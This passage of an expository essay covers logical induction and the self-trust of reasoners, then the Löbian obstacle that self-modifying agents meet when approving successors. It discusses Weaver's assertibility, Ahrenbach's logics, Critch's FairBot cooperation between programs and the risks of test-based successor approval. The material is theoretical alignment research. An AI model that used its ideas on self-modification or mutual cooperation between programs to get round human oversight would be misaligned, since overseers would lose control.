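As the paper acknowledges, someone who assumed that every theory was consistent until she saw a contradiction would do just as well on this test. But she would also trust PA*, the inconsistent theory whose contradictions are too long to find, whereas a logical inductor learns not to trust theories of this kind. If an efficient program lists an endless series of inconsistent theories, the inductor's confidence on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent tends to 1, however long the contradictions are. In one such series, the first theory adds to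 PA the false axiom that PA has a contradiction of at most 10 symbols, the second raises the limit to 100 symbols, the third to 1,000, and so on.

The inductor's confidence in Con(T) itself, by contrast, tends to a limit below 1. This is true of any sentence that T does not prove, and by Gödel's theorem T does not prove Con(T). For any sentence that T does not refute, the limit is above 0.

The limit is also above 0 if T does not prove its own inconsistency. *Logical Induction* omits this condition, but some consistent theories do prove their own inconsistency. One example is the theory N, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent. An inductor that learned from N's theorems would become increasingly certain that N is inconsistent, which is false if PA is consistent.

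The price of Con(T) cannot approach a dollar. If it did, the price of "T is inconsistent" would approach 0. A trader with one dollar could then spend 50 cents on a share of this sentence when the price reached 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it reached 25 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than her dollar. Since T never refutes the sentence, every share could always turn out to be worth a dollar, so her possible gain would have no limit.

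If T is consistent, this trader never makes any money. Her shares pay out only in structures with extra elements where Con(T) is false. The criterion treats such structures as possible because no theorem of T excludes them. Ruth, however, takes Con(PA) to be about the ordinary numbers, and she thinks PA's axioms are true of them. The result therefore shows that a logical inductor cannot become certain of Con(PA) by learning from PA's theorems alone, but not that Ruth should be less than certain of it.

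These theorems also do not answer the question about 99 per cent, because they do not specify how high the limit is. In the limit, the inductor gives each Con_n(T) a probability of exactly 1, so any finite number of them have a joint probability of 1. The doubt comes entirely from the step to "for every n", whereas in the preface to Ruth's book it builds up from small risks. A reasoner who became certain of such general statements by seeing all their instances would avoid this doubt, but the paper reports that no computable method can do this and also have coherent probabilities in the limit.

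### Trusting one's later beliefs

A logical inductor has a form of self-trust close to the one Christiano wanted. The theorem concerns a series of sentences that an efficient program can write down, one for each day n, and the price that each will have on some later day f(n). Let p be a threshold, such as 0.95. Let I be a number that is 0 if the later price is p or less, 1 if it is above p by at least a small margin, and in between if the price falls within the margin. Let J equal I if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem states that on day n:

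*The expected value of J is at least p times the expected value of I.*

Roughly, if the inductor learned that it would later be more than 95 per cent confident of a sentence, it would now be at least 95 per cent confident of it. This may fail by a small amount on any given day n, but the error tends to 0 as n grows. For example, suppose the inductor assigns a 40 per cent chance to later pricing a sentence clearly above 0.95, and no chance to the price falling within the margin just above 0.95. It must then assign at least about a 38 per cent chance to the price being clearly above 0.95 and the sentence being true.

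Unlike Christiano's condition, this one sets only a lower limit, and it concerns a range of later credences instead of an exact one. The paper constructs a logical inductor, so a reasoner can trust itself in this way without contradiction. The inductor's present confidence in a sentence is also, by a related theorem, approximately the average of the confidence it expects to have later, so it does not consider a claim unlikely while expecting to find it likely tomorrow.

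### Sentences about one's own confidence

The statement "at t, my credence in A will be below 0.5" caused trouble for a reasoner who wanted to be well calibrated about everything. A logical inductor assigns a price to a similar sentence every day: "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth a dollar. Otherwise, the sentence is false and the share is worth nothing. *Logical Induction* compares this to the surprise examination, since the sentence is true exactly when the inductor assigns it a probability below 50%.

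Traders' orders must change continuously with the price, so traders cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. If they could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would balance their orders. The price therefore tends to 50 cents as the days pass, and comes so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it is on. If the sentence mentions 80 cents instead, the price tends to 80 cents, and if the proportion of days on which the sentence is true settles, it settles at 80 per cent.

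In the paper's human version, a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how confident you are in this claim: "At ten tomorrow morning, you will be less than 80 per cent confident that this claim is true." If you become surer that it is true, you have reason to think it false, and vice versa. You end up so close to 80 per cent that you cannot tell what the scanner will show.

This requires that you not know your own credence exactly. A logical inductor knows its prices only approximately. If a price is inside or outside a given interval by more than a small margin, the inductor becomes nearly certain which is the case. The margin can shrink towards 0 over time, but there is no guarantee for prices within the margin of either bound.

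The self-trust theorem uses a gradual threshold for the same reason. A logical inductor should assign the sentence about 50 cents a very low probability given that the sentence's price will be exactly 50 cents, because the sentence is false at that price. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it should assign a probability of about one half. A reasoner who trusted her later credences even when she knew them exactly would wrongly assign one half in the first case too.

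### How little the guarantees say about today

All these results concern what happens as the number of days grows. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set every price on day 23 to 0, or ruin the prices on any other finite number of days. So Ruth cannot use the criterion to judge whether the credences she has this evening are reasonable.

The prices can also be incoherent on a given day. *Logical Induction* gives an example in which the inductor has not yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences, A and B. On day 17, it prices "A and B" at 12 cents but B alone at 1 cent. The usual formula for conditional probability divides the first price by the second, which would make A 1,200 per cent likely given B.

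Waiting is not a reliable remedy, because no program can calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any threshold below a dollar, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above the threshold if the sentence were a theorem. We could then search for a proof of the sentence while checking whether its price was ever at or below a threshold after the day calculated for it. If the sentence were a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it were not, its price would tend to a limit below a dollar, so we would eventually see a price that was too low. We could therefore determine for every sentence whether it is a theorem, which no program can do.

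Mercier and colleagues' objection to probabilities known only in the limit therefore applies here too. They accept that statisticians also rely on long-run results, but statisticians usually have some guarantee of how quickly their estimates improve. A program can compute the number a logical inductor gives each day, but that number may be bad, and we cannot compute the limit it approaches.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use and is not meant for practical use. It does not choose which sentences to consider, so it would not help Ruth decide which of her notes to compare. It is valuable because it shows that a reasoner that a computer could in principle run can trust its own later beliefs, be confident that its theory has no contradiction of any length it can name, and remain consistent in the limit, all at once.

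### Estimates that further arguments can change

A logical inductor becomes confident of Con_n(T) because traders profit from a pattern, and it needs no explanation of why the pattern holds. Christiano, Neyman and Xu are interested in reasoners that use explanations. They propose a heuristic estimator, which takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and returns an estimate that further arguments can change. The estimator treats two quantities as independent unless an argument shows that they are connected.

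They suggest that such an estimator could come to trust that ZFC is consistent because each finite part of it is. ZFC proves that each finite part is consistent, as PA does for its own parts, but it cannot combine these results into a proof that the whole theory is consistent. Even without such a proof, the estimator could base a high estimate on the results about finite parts, and lower it if someone found a contradiction.

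Nobody has yet built an estimator that could do this. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list properties such an estimator should have, but no candidate they know of has them all. They also leave open whether any estimator could accept the good arguments of this kind without accepting bad ones.

The argument about ZFC shows why this is difficult, because ZFC would prove that each of its finite parts is consistent even if ZFC were inconsistent. The theory N, which is consistent if PA is, proves that each of its finite parts is consistent but also that N as a whole is not. An estimator that relied on N's proofs would therefore have a good argument that N is consistent and a proof that it is not. If it let the proof override the argument, it would reach the wrong answer. It would need a reason to trust a theory, as Ruth has for PA, before using that theory's proofs as evidence.

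## Agents that reason about their own and their successors' reasoning

An agent that plans to hand its work to a new version of itself must judge a way of reasoning that may be the same as its own.

An agent is reflectively consistent if, on examining its own way of reasoning or deciding, it would not choose to replace it. An agent can be reflectively consistent without being logically consistent. Ruth's 300 claims and the statement in her preface cannot all be true, so her beliefs are logically inconsistent. But when she examines how she arrived at them, she finds nothing to change, because any method that avoided the inconsistency would make her give up many true beliefs. The mill's clerk adds every column five times, although he believes that adding it twice would be just as accurate. His beliefs could all be true, but he is not reflectively consistent, because he would change his method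 if he thought about it.

The Alignment Forum's page on *reflective stability* describes a stricter property. A reflectively stable agent approves only successors that think as it does. An agent that settles for any plan it expects to be good enough is reflectively consistent by the page's definition, because it would approve a successor that does the same. But it is not reflectively stable, because it might also approve a successor that always looks for the best plan.

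By either standard, an agent should accept a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Agents that act only on proof have trouble meeting even this requirement.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which can then do the same. They call these tiling agents because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. The most straightforward version fails because of a difficulty they call the Löbian obstacle.

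Suppose a program controls the sluice gates above Ruth's town. It may act only after proving in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the action is safe, meaning that it will not flood the town. An engineer offers to replace it with a successor that follows the same rule on a faster computer. Approving the replacement is also an action, so the program needs a proof that it is safe:

1. From the successor's code, the program proves that the successor will move a gate only after finding a proof in PA that the movement is safe.
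2. It follows that if the successor makes a movement, PA proves that the movement is safe.
3. To conclude that the movement really is safe, the program needs a general principle: for every movement, if PA proves that it is safe, then it is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this principle only if it also proves that every possible movement is safe.

One possible action is to open all the gates during a storm. If PA's theorems are true, PA does not prove that this is safe. It therefore does not prove the principle either, and the program has to reject the successor.

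It could do without the principle by working out every movement the successor will ever make and proving each one safe. But it would then have done all the successor's work in advance, so the faster computer would be useless.

The rejection is strange because the program routinely relies on PA's proofs. When it finds a proof that a movement is safe, it makes the movement without first proving that PA is trustworthy. It needs that general principle only to approve actions based on proofs it has not seen. So the program may be consistent and still unable to endorse its own way of deciding.

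### Successors that get weaker

The program could approve a successor that used a weaker theory. Let R₁ be PA plus the principle that whatever PA proves is true, let R₂ be R₁ plus the same principle about R₁, and so on. A program that uses R₁ can complete step 3 for a successor that uses PA, and a program that uses R₂ can complete it for a successor that uses R₁.

If the first program uses R₅, its successor can use R₄, the next can use R₃, and so on. After five replacements, the program in charge uses PA and cannot approve a successor that also uses PA. It could approve only successors that use weaker theories, such as finite parts of PA. Starting with R₅₀ would delay this, but the designers would have to decide in advance how many replacements to allow for. Each version can also prove less than the one before, although people usually replace a program to get a better one.

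### Two technical solutions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that technical methods can avoid the obstacle. One uses an infinite sequence of theories T₁, T₂, T₃, ..., each of which proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough for a goal such as "the town never floods", provided that PA can calculate what happens each day. If the town flooded, PA could prove it, so a theory that proved it never would is inconsistent.

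It is surprising that such a series exists, but here is one. Let Tₙ be PA with this extra axiom: "If x is the code of the first proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then the theory numbered x − n in the series PA, PA₁, PA₂, … is consistent." Each theory in that series adds the consistency of the one before. Tₙ can prove that the next theory, Tₙ₊₁, is consistent by considering two cases:

- ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, so Tₙ₊₁ is consistent too.
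- ZFC is inconsistent, and x codes the first proof of a contradiction. Everything in Tₙ₊₁ then follows from the theory numbered x − n, which Tₙ's own axiom states is consistent.

The second case requires x to be greater than n, which Tₙ can prove by checking the numbers up to n. If ZFC is consistent, all the extra axioms are true, because no number x meets their condition. The theories get weaker along the series but never weaker than PA. However, the program's trust in its successor depends on an axiom about a hypothetical contradiction in set theory. It is hard to see why a rational agent would reason like this, except to get around Löb's theorem.

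The other method, called parametric polymorphism, lets every successor use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified number, to the language of PA. The theory T then includes this principle for every sentence about κ: if κ is greater than 0 and T proves the sentence, then the sentence is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

The program's goal becomes "the town will not flood in the next κ days". Suppose the successor takes over tomorrow and acts only on proofs in T that the town will be safe for κ days from then. The program can conclude that the town will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. If it also proves that the town is safe today, it has the κ days that its own rule requires.

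This does not lead to a contradiction. If κ is 0, the new principle never applies, so T's theorems are true as long as PA's are. The principle is then also true if κ is 1, because it requires only that T's theorems be true when κ is 0. The same reasoning covers 2, 3 and every later number. People who follow this argument can conclude that the town will be safe for any number of days, but the program can prove only that it is safe for κ days. The program therefore has to give up the goal that the town never floods.

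Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledge that their methods only partly address the underlying puzzles about rational coherence.

### A system that verifies its own soundness

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) separates several forms of the problem. He imagines a machine that reasons in a theory S and may perform some action once it has proved a sentence A.

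Naturalistic trust is trust in another reasoner. Suppose the machine builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine cannot act on this report until it has checked every line of the proof, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

Reflective trust is trust in one's own reasoning. A machine that reasons in a formal system S might have a short proof that S proves A, even though every proof of A in S is too long to write out. Without reflective trust, the machine knows that A is provable but cannot act on A.

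A designer can solve both problems by allowing the machine to act on "S proves A" as well as on A. The designer has to trust S, but the machine does not have to prove that S is trustworthy. Weaver gives two further cases that this does not cover:

- The machine needs to prove that A(n) is true for every number n. It has proved that S proves each A(n) separately, but it cannot get from there to the general statement.
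- The machine has proved "A, or S proves A", but it cannot prove either half.

Ignoring the words "S proves" wherever they occur would not help. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Dropping every "PA proves" leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

Weaver's solution is to add the notion of assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in a particular formal theory. His axioms let the machine infer "A is assertible" from A, but they omit the reverse principle, "if A is assertible, then A". They also omit "A or not A" for sentences about assertibility.

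A version of the liar paradox shows why the reverse principle has to go. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible":

1. Suppose L. Then L is not assertible. But we can also infer from L that L is assertible, which is a contradiction. So L is false.
2. By the reverse principle, if L were assertible, it would be true. Since it is false, it is not assertible.
3. But that is what L states, so L is true after all.

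Without the reverse principle, the argument ends harmlessly at step 1.

Weaver's full system combines S with the axioms about assertibility and a further axiom stating that all the others are assertible. The system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and its rule of inference leads from assertible premises to assertible conclusions. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible.

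In this sense the system verifies its own soundness, but Löb's theorem still prevents it from proving "if I prove A, then A" for every A. This helps the machine only if its designer lets it act on proofs that A is assertible. It can then act in all four cases. For example, if the assistant has proved A, then A is assertible. If every A(n) is provable, then every A(n) is assertible, and by one of Weaver's axioms so is the general statement.

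The designer needs a reason to think that if the machine proves an action's safety is assertible, the action is safe. Weaver supplies one by showing that if S is sound, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. By Löb's theorem, the machine cannot establish this itself, so it still depends on someone else's trust in S.

If the successor acts on proofs that safety is assertible, the machine can conclude only that it is assertible that safety is assertible, and each further generation adds another layer. Weaver's result holds for any number of layers, so a designer who trusts S can allow for as many as needed.

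### Agents with less self-knowledge

Another solution is to remove one of the abilities that make Löb's proof possible. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) discusses the logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists use to describe rational agents. Löb's theorem holds for the beliefs of any agent who reasons like Smullyan's type 4 reasoner and can understand self-referential sentences. Such an agent believes every theorem of the logic that describes her and has positive introspection, meaning that if she believes something, she believes that she believes it.

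The most popular logics of knowledge and belief describe type 4 reasoners, and also assume either that an agent's beliefs are consistent or that whatever she knows is true. These assumptions lead to a contradiction if she can understand self-referential sentences. Since people clearly do understand such sentences, Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection, the principle that an agent who believes something also believes that she believes it.

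In one of Ahrenbach's two logics, an agent who believes p must not believe that she does not know p, but she need not believe that she believes p. If Ruth believes that Hale died in 1869, she cannot also believe that she doesn't know when he died. Ahrenbach considers a stronger rule, under which an agent who believes p also believes that she knows p, but rejects it because it would bring back positive introspection. His second logic is weaker than the first and requires only that an agent who believes p not know that she does not know p.

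This is realistic for Ruth, who cannot always say what she believes. It suits the gate program less well, since the program could keep a list of everything it has proved and consult it. To use Ahrenbach's solution, the program's designers would have to withhold self-knowledge that they could easily give it.

Both logics also face a simpler contradiction that does not depend on introspection. Consider the sentence "Ruth does not know this sentence":

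1. If she knew it, it would be true, because whatever she knows is true. But then she would not know it. So she does not know it.
2. That is what the sentence states, so we have proved the sentence.
3. In Ahrenbach's logics, agents know every theorem. So Ruth does know it, which contradicts step 1.

Philosophers call this the paradox of the knower. To avoid it, Ahrenbach would have to either deny that agents know every theorem or restrict which sentences they can understand. The same argument does not work against his account of belief, because beliefs can be false.

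### Whether a limit on proof length helps

The gate program has limited time and memory, so perhaps it needs to trust only short proofs. Löb's theorem does not prevent this if the limit on length is fixed. For any particular movement and number k, PA proves "if PA has a proof of at most k symbols that this movement is safe, then it is safe". The proof checks every candidate of at most k symbols. The implication holds if one of them proves that the movement is safe, because PA then proves this too, and it also holds if none does, because the condition is then false.

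As with the finite consistency statements, there is also a much shorter argument, whose length is at most a fixed power of k. If it takes k² symbols, a program that can handle proofs of 10¹² symbols could approve a successor limited to proofs of a million symbols, which could approve one limited to a thousand. Each successor would keep all the axioms but be limited to shorter proofs.

Designers would prefer one general proof that worked for every limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that Löb's theorem has a version for this case. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that sets a limit on proof length for each k. The theorem is as follows:

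*Suppose S proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. Then S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.*

The theorem requires that S can represent every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations. The limit f(k) must also grow faster than the length of the proof S needs to verify a proof whose own length is proportional to log k. Critch's argument follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem and counts the symbols at each step.

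The limit f(k) can be very small compared with k. If the work of verifying a proof is proportional to its length, f(k) could be (log₂ k)², which is only about 1,600 when k is 10¹². So S can prove a general principle of trust in even quite short proofs only for statements that it can already prove for all large k. A bounded reasoner can confirm that her proofs are reliable up to higher and higher limits, with more work each time, but she can confirm it for every limit at once only for statements she could prove without the principle.

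### Programs that prove each other's cooperation

Critch uses the theorem to show that two programs with access to each other's code can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0, so each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

A program called FairBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, one would expect both searches to fail, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens in this case, and none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

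In fact, the two programs cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy":

1. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true.
2. S can prove step 1 for every k from FairBot's code.
3. By Critch's theorem, S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.
4. The general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols. If k is large, the proof is within the limit, so both programs find it and cooperate.

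Step 1 is true without assuming that S is trustworthy, because finding the proof makes FairBot cooperate, just as believing in the cure made it work in Smullyan's story. Löb's theorem cannot help the gate program in this way, because proving that a gate movement is safe does not make it safe.

If S is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too. It can also cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own, if they follow a similar rule. Earlier programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so a difference as small as an added comment could make them defect.

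Critch expected that in real theorem provers, the work needed to verify a proof would be proportional to the proof's length, and later research on these programs assumed this. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced the assumption with a proof that, for a specific system based on PA, the work grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. They checked the argument with the proof assistant Lean. This bound is enough for the theorem because its proof only requires verifying proofs whose length is at most some power of log k, and the sixteenth power of such a length is much smaller than k when k is large.

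However, k may have to be enormous. When k is 10¹², (log₂ k)¹⁶ is about 4 × 10²⁵, and it stays above k until k exceeds 10³². The polynomial bound therefore does not guarantee that FairBot will cooperate at any limit a real computer could search, although what is actually needed may be much lower than the bound.

Duclaux and colleagues also show that a program cannot always prove, within its own limit on proof length, that a search with that limit will fail. Suppose a program searches for a proof in S, of at most k symbols, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So if S is sound, the search fails and the program defects, but S has no proof of this within k symbols.

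It is an open question whether their system can prove, in about k symbols, that it has no contradiction of length k. If it cannot, a program cannot certify a search as deep as its own, even for a particular limit.

### Agents that act on evidence

Most agents rely on others' reasoning without first proving it sound. If Ruth hires an assistant to add up wages, she accepts his totals because the ones she has checked were right. Weaver's machine could not trust its assistant even though it knew exactly how the assistant reasoned, but Ruth can trust hers because she needs to believe only that his totals are usually right. Löb's theorem does not rule out that belief.

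Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to reasoners who use probabilities, and sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Christiano and colleagues think a heuristic estimator could plausibly trust itself. If it learned of a good argument for a high estimate, it could raise its estimate without seeing the argument. They point out that Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this, but they do not prove it possible.

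Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a real program that rewrites its own code. It has added better editing tools and a record of its previous attempts and why they failed. The program builds an archive of its versions and tests them on programming tasks. Since it does not have to prove that a new version is better, the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

But an agent that relies on tests may approve a bad successor. A new gate program could work perfectly for a thousand ordinary days and still open the wrong gate in its first storm. Small risks also add up over many replacements. If each successor has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that a thousand successors are all safe is about 37 per cent. A successor that reasons like the original is also likely to share its faults. If Ruth taught her assistant to look for contradictions exactly as she does, he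 would probably miss many of the ones she misses.

An agent can sometimes avoid these risks without proving that its successor reasons correctly. Suppose the engineer adds a simple device that blocks any command to open all the gates at once. The old program can then prove from the device's design that the new one will never open them all at once, whatever the new program proves or believes. The old program would still need tests to judge the movements the device allows.
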